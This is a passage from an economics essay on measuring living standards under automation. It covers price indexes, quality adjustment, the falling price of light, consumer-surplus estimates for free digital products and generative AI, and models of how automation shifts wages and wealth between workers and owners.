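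A household that would have been happy with the old model now has to pay $20 more for a television, even though the hedonically adjusted index shows televisions getting cheaper. Hedonic adjustment values a feature at what buyers pay for it on average, which may be more than the feature is worth to people on a tight budget.

### New products

A new product has no earlier price to compare with. In *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) ask whether a person with $1,000 would rather shop from the Sears catalogue of 1893 or that of 1993. Prices rose more than tenfold between those years according to official indexes, which strongly favours the 1893 catalogue, but it has no video recorders or compact-disc players. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most people would say they need three, five or seven times as much money in 1993 to live as well, but not ten.

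In theory, statisticians could assign a new product a price for the period before its launch, equal to the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. Economists call this the virtual price. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that the virtual price of a new breakfast cereal, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, was about twice its shop price. If demand falls in a straight line between the two prices, buyers gain a consumer surplus worth half of what they spend on the cereal. From a rough calculation for all new cereals, Hausman concluded that the CPI might overstate cereal prices by as much as 25%.

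Sceptics reply that people can eat only so much breakfast, so a new cereal mostly replaces an old one, and that advertising creates some of the demand. Bresnahan and Gordon add that if shoppers switch to low hemlines one year and back to high ones a few years later, this method would count a gain both times, although nobody is better off than at the start.

In practice, the bureau does not estimate virtual prices. It adds a new product to the basket some time after launch and follows its price from then on, so the index misses any earlier fall in price. Video recorders entered the CPI in 1987, about ten years after they began selling in large numbers. Cars entered in 1935. Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg estimated that the price of a car of given quality fell by about 5% a year relative to other prices between 1906 and 1940. At that pace, the relative price had fallen by more than three-quarters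 before cars entered the index. Free digital products are harder to account for because they have no price to follow.

### The price of light

William Nordhaus chose lighting to test how inaccurate official price indexes can be, because people have always wanted light and it can be measured in a physical unit. In 1996 he published a history of the price of light from cave fires to modern bulbs. A lumen measures how much light a source gives off, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, and a modern bulb nearly 100 times as much.

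Nordhaus measured the light from the oldest technologies himself. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kg of wood and measured the firelight with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. The wood lasted three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a brighter light. Knowing how much light each fuel gave, he could convert its price into a price of light.

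Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of rising living standards, reports his estimates of how much light each source gives per watt. An open fire gives 0.002 lumens per watt, a whale-wax candle 0.1, an early gas lamp 0.25, an electric bulb of 1883 2.6, an ordinary bulb of 1990 14, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 68. The table shows how long a person had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about what a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes.

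| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Stone Age | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.4 seconds |

A conventional index misses most of the fall in the price of light because it follows the prices of lamps and fuel. If a household in 1992 replaced an ordinary bulb with a compact fluorescent one, each lumen-hour would take about 79% less electricity. The price of electricity would be the same, so an index of fuel prices would not change.

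Nordhaus estimated that the dollar price of light fell to a three-hundredth of its 1800 level by 1992. Relative to an index based on fuel prices, it fell by 3.6% a year, or roughly 900-fold over the 192 years, so the index must have about tripled.

British records show a similar fall. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, found that light in the United Kingdom in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price, after adjusting for inflation. Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which extends their series, puts the price of a million lumen-hours at around £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices.

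Such a huge fall in one price does not make people hundreds of times richer. When people used tallow candles, 60 hours of work a year paid for one candle burning for two hours and twenty minutes every evening. In 1992 the same light took about five seconds of work, so someone who wanted no more light would save about one working week a year, or 2% of their working time. The rest of the gain comes from using more light. According to Fouquet and Pearson, light use per person was 6,500 times higher in 2000 than in 1800, and income per person was 15 times higher. Spending on light per person had therefore about doubled at most, and its share of income had fallen to around a seventh of its 1800 level.

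Nordhaus then made a more speculative estimate of the error in the whole price index. He sorted products into three groups by how much technology had changed them, from food cooked at home to transport and medical care, and assumed a rate of error for each group. The table shows what his estimates imply for American real wages between 1800 and 1992.

| | Rise in real wages | Growth per year | Income per person in 1800, in 1991 dollars |
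|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 13-fold | 1.3% | $1,300 |
| Nordhaus, low estimate of the error | 40-fold | 1.9% | $430 |
| Nordhaus, high estimate of the error | 190-fold | 2.8% | $90 |

An error of 0.6 points a year is therefore enough to triple the growth in real wages over two centuries. The last column comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who worked backwards from the $17,200 a year that Americans had available to spend on average in 1991. Nobody could live on $90 a year at 1991 prices, so the high estimate can't literally describe life in 1800. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that part of the problem is valuing inventions only by modern tastes. A person in 1800 spent money mainly on things like food, which have changed much less than lighting, and would not have valued the millionth lumen as much as the first.

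### The Boskin Commission

The best-known estimate of the error in the CPI comes from five economists, led by Michael Boskin, whom the Senate Finance Committee appointed in 1995. The Boskin Commission concluded that the index would overstate the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Over 20 years, an error of 1.1 points a year would make a rise in real wages of about 24% look like no change.

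The finding was politically sensitive because the government uses the CPI to raise Social Security pensions and income tax brackets each year. If the index overstates inflation, pensioners get a real increase that Congress may not have intended, and taxpayers get a real tax cut. The commission reported that the overstatement would add about $1 trillion to the national debt by 2008.

Critics argued that the bureau might already be crediting too much to better quality. The bureau's own study found that its quality adjustments lowered measured inflation by about 1.8 points in 1995. If a third of that was unjustified, correcting it would cancel more than half of the commission's 1.1-point estimate. A reply to Boskin in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought the bureau might be overstating quality gains by at least as much as the commission thought it was understating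 them.

The 1.1-point figure also describes the index as it was in 1996. The bureau has since changed its methods, so subtracting 1.1 points from today's inflation rate would be a mistake. *How To Improve The Consumer Price Index*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that improvements to the index would lower measured inflation by 0.7 points a year compared with the early 1990s.

### Growth missed when products are replaced

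Imputation creates another error, which the Boskin Commission did not emphasise. More than 3% of the items in the CPI leave the market each month, many because a competitor has introduced something better. If statisticians assume that a lost item's price changed like the prices of the surviving items, they leave out the products that improved most.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, give an example of how price indexes can understate growth. Prices rise by 4% for the 80% of products that do not improve. Existing makers improve another 10%, and new makers replace the last 10% with better products. Both of these groups become 6% cheaper after adjusting for quality, so true inflation is 2%. Statisticians who ignore the last group calculate 2.9%. If spending grows by 4%, true growth is 2%, but they report 1.1%.

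To estimate the size of this error, Aghion and colleagues looked at American workplaces from 1983 to 2013. They assumed that new products come from new workplaces. If the products of older workplaces were keeping up in quality and price, these workplaces would keep their share of the market. Their method is roughly

missing growth = yearly percentage fall in the older workplaces' market share ÷ (σ − 1)

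where σ is the elasticity of substitution between sellers. If it is high, a small advantage is enough to take a lot of business, so a given loss of share implies less missing growth. In hotels and restaurants σ is 2.82 and missing growth is 2.7 points a year, which means that older workplaces lost about 5% of their share each year.

For all private business outside farming, missing growth was 0.54 percentage points a year. Adding this to measured productivity growth of 1.87% gives 2.41%, so official figures missed more than a fifth of the total. About a third of the missing growth came from hotels and restaurants and more than a quarter from shops, perhaps because national chains were opening new branches. Manufacturing accounted for only about 2%, so this kind of error hides little of the gain from factory machines.

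The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Changing σ − 1 by a quarter in either direction puts missing growth at 0.43 or 0.72 points. Counting new workplaces as soon as they open, instead of after five years, cuts it to 0.23. The estimate also assumes no missing growth in health care, education and construction, because the source for σ had no usable value for them. A new restaurant can also win customers through advertising or a better location, which the method would count as higher quality.

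### Factory prices and the productivity slowdown

In manufacturing the bigger problem is how statisticians adjust for quality. According to *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, the bureau uses hedonic adjustment for 36 of the 273 basic categories in the CPI, but for only three in its producer price index. Televisions show how much this can matter. Between 1997 and 2023 their price in the consumer figures fell by 15.4% a year, which adds up to the 98% fall mentioned earlier. The producer price of audio and video equipment fell by only 1.1% a year, or about 25% in total. Part of the gap arises because the producer figure covers other equipment too, but consumer prices for that equipment also fell much faster than 1.1% a year.

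Across durable goods, producer and import prices rose 2.6 points a year faster than consumer prices. The understatement of TFP growth reported earlier is smaller, at 1.4 points, because factories also buy some of these products. If a computer maker's chips improved more than the statistics show, it also used more chip power than recorded, which accounts for part of its extra output. In computers and electronics, the understatement is 5.5 points a year. Outside manufacturing, TFP growth is overstated by about 0.25 points because shops and offices use better equipment than the figures show.

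This error does not affect measured real wages, because statisticians calculate those with consumer prices. It does affect premise 1, because it hides how much cheaper factory production has become. The estimate assumes that the consumer indexes are right and the producer indexes are wrong. If hedonic adjustment overstates the improvement in televisions, part of the gap would come from an error in the consumer indexes. The paper acknowledges this possibility but notes that the few detailed studies of product features point the other way.

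Optimists about technology sometimes use such errors to explain why productivity growth has been so slow since about 2005. For this to work, the error must have grown, because a constant error would lower measured growth equally before and after 2005. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf concluded in 2016, as did Chad Syverson, that unmeasured gains in information and communication technology could not account for the slowdown.

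The two studies above support them. Aghion and colleagues found that measured productivity growth fell by 1.70 percentage points between 1996–2005 and 2006–2013, and correcting for missing growth reduces the fall only to 1.53 points. In the Philadelphia Fed's paper, which Syverson co-wrote, the understatement in durable manufacturing was slightly larger before 2009 than after. Corrected manufacturing TFP growth still slows sharply, from 2.0% a year to 0.5%, though the official figure since 2009 is lower, at about zero.

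### When products get worse

Quality can also fall without statisticians noticing, and some automation makes this likely. A shop that replaces cashiers with self-checkout machines saves money partly by having customers do the scanning. If its prices stay the same, the index does not change. If they fall by 1%, the index counts that as a gain without subtracting anything for the shoppers' time. The index also misses longer waits to reach a person by telephone.

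Measured improvements may also be worth little. Bresnahan and Gordon noted in 1996 that hedonic indexes count a faster computer as a better one, even if more demanding software uses up the extra speed. Some inventions also create part of the need they meet. Modern suburbs make cars very valuable to their residents, but many households in 1895 could walk to the shops. Asking today's drivers what they would pay to keep their cars therefore overstates how much cars improved life.

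### Prices in hours of work

Time prices avoid some of these problems. Michael Cox, an economist at the Dallas Fed, and the journalist Richard Alm popularised them in the 1990s, and Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley used them in their book *Superabundance* (2022) to argue that resources are becoming more plentiful. The calculation is

time price = money price ÷ hourly wage

Buying 1,000 lumen-hours of light took 5.4 hours of work in 1800 and 0.00012 hours in 1992, so the time price of light fell 45,000-fold. Time prices need no adjustment for inflation because they divide a price by a wage from the same year. The money price of light fell about 300-fold, which means hourly money wages rose about 150-fold.

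The result depends on whose wage goes into the formula. In the radio economy, the time price of a concert stayed the same at the typical wage but doubled for the worker whose pay did not rise. If automation holds down the pay of some workers, a time price based on the average wage doesn't show how the workers in dispute fare. The formula can't be used for a worker who has lost a job, because that worker has no wage.

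The choice of products matters just as much, because a list of light bulbs, televisions and food makes progress look faster than one of medical care, child care and rent.

Averaging the time prices of many products requires deciding how much weight each should get, which again means choosing a basket. Time prices also don't solve the quality problem. The calculation works for light because a lumen-hour in 1992 is the same as one in 1800. But cars and hospital stays have changed over the past 50 years, and the hours of work needed to buy one don't reflect improvements unless someone first estimates what those improvements are worth.

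## What free and nearly free products are worth

A free product has no price for an index to track, and its time price is zero however much people value it. To measure what it adds to living standards, economists estimate its consumer surplus (the maximum buyers would have paid, minus what they did pay).

### Why GDP can miss the gain

Suppose five households differ in the most they would pay each year for an encyclopedia. At $25, three buy it.

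| Household | Most it would pay | Surplus at a price of $25 | Surplus if it is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| B | $40 | $15 | $40 |
| C | $30 | $5 | $30 |
| D | $20 | does not buy | $20 |
| E | $10 | does not buy | $10 |
| Total | | $45 | $150 |

If a free online encyclopedia of the same quality replaces the printed one, consumer surplus rises by $105 a year, while spending on encyclopedias falls from $75 to zero. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts the goods and services a country produces at their market prices, so the industry's contribution falls by $75. Total GDP also falls if the printers find no other work. If they find other work, and households spend the $75 on what the printers now make, GDP stays the same and does not include the $105 gain.

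This has happened with real encyclopedias and with music, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers point out in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They also note that the information sector's official share of US GDP was about 4% to 5% in 2016, the same as 35 years earlier.

### Choice experiments

A free product isn't sold at different prices, so its demand curve can't be drawn from sales data. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers instead offered people money to give products up. Their Facebook experiment had four steps.

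1. They recruited a representative sample of American Facebook users.
2. They asked each person one question, which was whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a certain sum. The sum varied from person to person, between $1 and $1,000.
3. They told everyone that they would pick one respondent in 200 and carry out that person's choice. Anyone they picked who had chosen the money would get it at the end of the month, after a check that they had stayed off Facebook.
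4. They plotted the share of people who kept Facebook at each sum, which gives a demand curve. The sum at which half keep it is the median valuation, and the area under the curve is the mean.

The third step gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who would quit for $30 but turns down $50 risks losing $20 of benefit, and can't get a better offer by holding out.

The median user needed $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The two 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance. In a laboratory experiment with European students, the median student needed €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €59 to give up digital maps and nothing to give up Twitter. In follow-up interviews, the students said they used WhatsApp every day to coordinate with family, friends, classmates and colleagues.

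In a larger survey, where nobody had to give anything up, the median American valued a year of search engines at $17,530, email at $8,414 and social media at $322. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the figures for search engines and email are so high because many people need these services for their jobs.

### Willingness to accept and willingness to pay

These experiments measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. It usually exceeds willingness to pay, the most that the same person would pay to get it, partly because income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for. The figure for search engines is more than a third of the yearly spending of the $50,000 household in the earlier examples. Few such households could pay that much to keep using search engines, though any of them could ask for it to stop. People tend to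 mind losing something they have more than they enjoy gaining it. People who have never paid for a product may also give a low figure in protest if a researcher asks what they would pay for it.

Economists usually prefer willingness to accept for valuing things people already have. But willingness to pay is a reasonable measure of how much better off people are than before a product existed, and it would probably give a smaller estimate.

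Willingness to accept has the practical advantage of already accounting for the price. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 a month to a subscriber who pays $20 for it. Giving it up would save the subscriber $20, so $30 a month would be enough to compensate for the loss, and that $30 is also the consumer surplus.

### The estimates for generative AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They surveyed American adults who had used such tools, in July 2025 and again in March 2026. Each person saw one offer ($1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500) to give up all AI tools for a month. They then multiplied the mean monthly valuation by 12 and by the number of users, which they took from a separate survey of generative AI use among adults.

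| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, about $19 billion from more users, and the rest from the combined effect of the two. An earlier estimate by three of the researchers put the total for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue for the four main sellers, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

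Individual valuations have since stopped growing. *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the estimate, reports that the total reached $183 billion in July 2026, but that valuations per user had fallen slightly since March. The total grew after March only because there were more users, and $183 billion implies at least 122 million of them. Late adopters may value the tools less than early ones did, or the small fall may be chance.

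The offers in these surveys were hypothetical. Nobody gave up AI or received any money, so people had less reason to think hard about their answers than in the Facebook experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any resulting bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make the trend more reliable than the level.

The survey's respondents may also be keener on AI than most users. Of those surveyed in March, 25.5% said they had a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of all adults under 65. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used the card payments of 174 million Americans and found that only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Part of the gap exists because the survey counted subscriptions that employers pay for. But if the survey also drew in unusually heavy users, its valuations are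 too high, because frequency of use predicts a person's valuation better than anything else the survey measured. The median valuation was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent ones.

Other choices make the estimate too low. The user count leaves out people over 64, and a person might want more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month.

### How much depends on a few high valuations

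The mean valuation in March was eleven times the median. If every user valued AI at the median of $11.40 a month, the total for 115.3 million users would be about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published figure. The same calculation for July 2025 gives $4 billion.

The median does not give the true total, because people with high valuations are part of the total too. But their valuations are the hardest to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the answers:

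share of users who keep AI when offered $p = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ median)^b)

Here b measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The published median and mean imply that b is about 0.4. Whenever b is below 1, the curve falls so slowly that the mean grows without limit as the cut-off rises. The researchers set the cut-off at $500, their highest offer, which 12% of respondents refused. The table shows the mean that the same curve gives with other cut-offs.

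| Method | Value per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $11.40 | $16 billion |
| Mean, counting valuations up to $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| Mean, counting valuations up to $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| Mean, counting valuations up to $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

On this curve, the quarter of users who would refuse $170 a month account for nearly nine-tenths of the published total.

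The choice between the average and the median also affects who seems to get most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total for consumer surplus with worldwide revenue from generative AI tools, about $14.2 billion, and conclude that consumers get most of the gain, in line with Nordhaus's estimate for innovation in general. With the median, American users' surplus is only slightly larger than the sellers' worldwide revenue. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, one user with the average surplus adds the equivalent of 3% to real income, while one with the median surplus adds about 0.3%.

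### Use at work

Almost half of respondents (48.6%) use AI for their jobs, and they value it more than other users do. Respondents as a whole estimated that AI supports about 20% of their work on average, with a median of 10%. Some of the surplus is therefore the value of AI as a tool for producing other things, which statisticians may already have counted.

Suppose a freelance translator earns an extra $300 a month because AI lets her take on more work. She would want at least $300 to give up AI for a month, but that $300 is already part of her income, and so of GDP. Adding it again as consumer surplus would count the same money twice. If AI instead lets her earn the same amount in fewer hours, her surplus is a gain in free time that GDP leaves out.

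Her $300 may also shrink as other translators start using AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers do so. A worker who uses it may therefore still have an advantage over colleagues. Once all translators use it, competition may push down the price of a translation, passing the gain to customers. She would still want a large payment to give up AI, because without it she could not match her rivals' prices. Her valuation would then mostly reflect what she would lose by being the only translator without AI.

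### Paying for things that do not help

A more basic objection is that people may pay for products that do not make them better off. Surplus estimates assume that people know what a product does for them. Economists have tested this assumption most thoroughly on social media.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a randomly chosen group of users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also reported being happier and more satisfied with their lives. After the experiment they used Facebook less than before and valued it less.

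If a month away from Facebook teaches people that they need it less than they thought, their original valuations were too high, and so was the consumer surplus calculated from them. Allcott and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously. The valuations may also have fallen because users had lost the habit. People also want things other than happiness from a product, and someone may reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed about an election.

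### Products that people use because others do

A person can also judge a product correctly and still wish that it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Their later paper, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes the experiment, which involved more than 1,000 American college students. Each student stated the smallest payment they would accept to turn off an app for four weeks. The researchers said they would later draw an offer at random, and that only students who had asked for no more than that amount could receive it.

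They then told students that the other participants at their university would also be asked to quit. Next they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for every participant at the university to quit, including themselves.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user quits | users need $55 | users need $47 |
| Other students get the same offer | users need $39 | users need $37 |
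| Everyone taking part quits | users would pay $24 | users would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part quits, counting non-users' answers too | students would pay $43 | students would pay $9 |

The standard method uses only the first row. Multiplying $55 by the number of TikTok users would give a large benefit, even though the average user in this experiment would pay to get rid of the app. People stay because quitting alone means missing what everyone else is talking about. Among Instagram users who wished the app did not exist, 76% gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

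The students' direct answers do not fully match these results. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on its presence at their university, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%. College students may also care more about missing out than older adults do. Some of the researchers founded a company that helps groups take time away from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

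### Whether this applies to AI tools

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest AI equivalent of the Facebook experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. Their emotional state, broader well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

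This is weaker evidence against the surplus estimates than the Facebook result, since general well-being did not improve. Working time also stayed about the same, but that does not show whether people got less done. About a quarter of the one-day group and a seventh of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, which could distort a small effect.

The experiment also left out the users who account for most of the estimated $172 billion surplus, because it included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. Programmers who rely on AI all day, for example, may be much worse off without it.

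Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 users of its chatbot Claude, found that how people approached AI was more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. People who are already doing well may approach AI differently, so this doesn't show that a better approach makes people happier.

The social media trap seems less likely to apply to chatbots, which people mostly use alone. In this respect they are more like Maps, which Bursztyn and colleagues included for comparison. Only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps. But AI may have similar effects where people compete. A student whose classmates all polish their essays with AI, or a job applicant whose rivals each send out a hundred tailored letters, may feel forced to use it too. AI can also affect people who don't use it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some participants asked friends,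 relatives and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. When someone asks a chatbot instead, the friend also loses a conversation, and the user's willingness to accept does not include that loss. Researchers could estimate the size of such effects by asking people what they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone around them to give up AI for a month.

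## Who gains and who loses

Automation affects a household through its pay, through the prices of what it buys, and through the income from what it owns, such as shares or savings. Together these give roughly

change in real income = share of income from work × change in pay + share of income from property × change in that income − sum over all products of (share of spending × change in price)

with every change as a percentage.

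In the earlier example, machines cut the price of one product by 6%, which raised the real income of a household that spends $50,000 a year by 0.3%, or $150. Suppose this household lives on wages, and its pay falls by 5% because the machines took over its work. It loses $2,500 a year and saves $150. It would need 17 such price falls to be as well off as before (2,500 ÷ 150 = 16.7). Each product takes up 5% of its budget, so machines would have to cut the prices of 17 of the 20 products it buys by 6%, without cutting its pay again. If a monopolist facing linear demand makes each product, the household saves only about $60 on each and would need 42 price falls.

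Income from property could make up the difference, but only for households that own some. At a return of 5% a year, the household would need an extra $47,000 of wealth to replace the remaining $2,350. As noted earlier, the wealthiest tenth of Americans own almost 90% of the shares.

### When new technology must raise the average wage

Machines can lower some people's wages, but it is harder to see how they could lower the average wage, because they let the economy produce more. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) works out the conditions under which the average real wage must rise. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the central idea to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, whose version of the argument uses only arithmetic.

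Suppose an economy makes a single product, which people can either consume or use as equipment. A unit sells for $100 and takes four hours of work at $20 an hour, plus $20 for the use of capital. Then a machine does one of those hours of work for $17. A unit now costs $97 to make, so firms expand and compete for workers until the cost is back to $100. At that point workers earn $63 for three hours, or $21 an hour. Wages have risen by 5%, even though labour's share of the product has fallen from 80% to 63%.

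The same reasoning applies to any technology that meets the conditions. Wages are what is left of output after firms pay for capital and materials. Firms add machines until the last one only just covers its cost, so extra machines don't reduce the amount left for wages, and any gain in productivity goes to workers.

Caselli and Manning's result rests on five conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters | How doubtful it is |
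|---|---|---|
| Doubling all inputs doubles output | If land or a rare mineral is also scarce, its owners can take the gain | Doubtful where land matters, as in housing |
| The interest rate stays the same | If capital becomes more expensive, its owners take part of the gain | Very doubtful |
| Markets are competitive, or at least markups don't rise | If markups rise, sellers keep part of the gain | Disputed, like the evidence on markups |
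| All households buy the same mix of products | Otherwise some people's cost of living falls less than others' | False, though the differences are usually modest |
| Equipment does not become more expensive relative to consumer goods | If it does, owners of existing equipment gain at workers' expense | Held for decades, but computer prices have risen in 2026 |

Even when all five conditions hold, the result applies only to the average. Most workers could lose while a few gain a great deal, and some kinds of work could stop paying anything. Caselli and Manning also show that at least one type of worker must gain, even if equipment becomes more expensive, and that every type gains if people can move freely between occupations. They consider free movement a fair approximation in the long run, because employment in different occupations has changed far more than relative wages have. But long-run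 movement between occupations, such as school leavers training as engineers, will not help a 55-year-old welder much.

The comparison also leaves out the years of transition, because it is between two economies that have finished adjusting. In the model, if robots could do everything people do, wages and all prices would fall to zero. Caselli and Manning call this "total abundance" and say their method is poorly suited to it.

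### When owners of wealth take the gain

The condition about interest rates is the most important one to doubt. In the example, the same workers make a third more units, and each unit uses 1.85 times as much capital, so the economy needs almost two and a half times as much capital. If savers will provide this much only for a 10% higher payment, capital costs $40.70 a unit instead of $37. That leaves $59.30 for three hours of work, or $19.77 an hour, which is less than workers earned before the machine. Firms won't go back to the old method, because at these prices it would cost $101 a unit, compared with $100 using the machine.

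Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology would raise interest rates in the long run. In standard models, people save more whenever the return exceeds a fixed rate that reflects their impatience, so the return always comes back to that rate. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, give a reason. Fortunes don't last for ever. People die, divide estates among heirs, spend lavishly or make bad investments, so the economy has to keep rebuilding its wealth, and a higher return is needed to sustain a larger amount of it. In the simplest version of their model,

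return on wealth − impatience rate = p × σ × capital's share of net income

where p is the yearly chance that a household loses its fortune and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With their values of 4.5% for p and 2 for σ, a rise in capital's share from 20% to 25% raises the return by 0.45 percentage points a year. This seems small, but it compounds, and large fortunes grow faster for as long as they last.

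Moll and colleagues then used a fuller model, with risky investments, to simulate the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. The table compares the long-run change in income in this model with that in a standard model, where savers supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged long-run return.

| Place in the income distribution | Change in income | Change in the standard model |
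|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | −5% to −10% | +10% to +18% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | About zero | +10% to +18% |
| Top 1% | About +20% | +10% to +18% |
| Top 0.1% | About +55% | +10% to +18% |

Real wages fall by 10% at the 25th percentile and rise by 7% at the 95th, while the average wage barely changes. The economy's productivity rises by only about 2%.

These figures probably overestimate automation's effect. Moll and colleagues chose the amount of automation so that their model would match the whole fall in labour's share of income, which may have had other causes too. The rich also get richer much more slowly in the model than they did in the actual economy. The fall in interest rates on government bonds since 1980 seems to contradict the theory, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth as a whole, including shares and businesses, rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage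 points. Capital income explains between 30% and 70% of income growth at the very top, depending on the data and assumptions.

### Gains for one generation, losses for the next

Automation can also raise older workers' pay while lowering younger workers' pay. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people do junior work to qualify for senior work. If juniors earn $40,000 a year and seniors $60,000, and a machine can do junior work for 10% less, junior pay falls to $36,000. Firms then use more junior work, which makes each senior more valuable, so by the paper's formula senior pay rises to about $64,400.

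A worker earns slightly more over a whole career than before, but more of the pay comes late in the career. If interest makes a dollar in the second half of a career worth two-thirds of a dollar in the first half, the career's value falls by 1.4%. Fewer people then choose it, so the economy has fewer experienced workers and long-run output falls. People who were already senior when the machine arrived do best, because they get the higher pay without having taken the lower pay first.

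If a machine saves enough, the gain in productivity outweighs the loss of experience. For industrial robots, Asriyan and colleagues estimate that total output rose, counting what people produce outside the labour market, but that almost none of the gain appeared in GDP because so many people left the labour force. American industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, and their workforces grew older, as the model predicts.

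### What happened to wages

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much of the work done in 1980 by each of the 500 groups of American workers described earlier had since been taken over by machines. Groups that lost more tasks had much slower wage growth, and these task losses account for 50% to 70% of the change in the country's wage structure between 1980 and 2016. The real pay of men without a high school diploma was about 15% lower in 2016 than in 1980. In their later estimate, which allows for the loss of jobs that paid a wage premium, automation accounts for 52% of the rise in inequality between groups.

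Comparisons between groups show who fell behind whom, but they don't directly show how much cheaper goods helped, because a fall in the price of cars reaches every group. Comparisons between places have the same problem. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. It estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries the area had before robots spread and from how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. Using European figures reduces the risk that local events in America drove both robot adoption and wages. One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's wages by 0.77% and its employment by about six people per robot, compared with areas without exposure.

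Other areas gain from cheaper products and from the profits on robots, so the national effect must be smaller than the local one. Acemoglu and Restrepo included these gains by using a model of trade between areas. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages nationally by about 0.42%, or $210 a year for a household that earns $50,000. The number of robots rose by about that much between 1993 and 2007. The wage estimate depends on the model as well as the data, but it is one of the few that count both cheaper goods and lower pay.

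*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2021) found that robots slightly raised average real wages in Denmark. Humlum linked Danish firms' robot purchases to records of their workers. After buying robots, firms increased output by about 20% and spent 20% less on production workers' wages, but their total wage bill rose by 8% because they hired more technicians and engineers. Humlum then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the effect on real wages, which accounts for lower prices.

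| Danish workers | Effect of robots on real wages |
|---|---|
| All workers, on average | +0.8% |
| Production workers in manufacturing | −5.4% |
| Technicians, engineers and researchers | +3.3% |

After allowing for the cheaper goods, the production workers' loss is therefore close to the 5% in the example. It would have been eight times as large if workers had been unable to change occupations. Older production workers bore most of the welfare loss, while younger ones benefited from being able to move into technical work.

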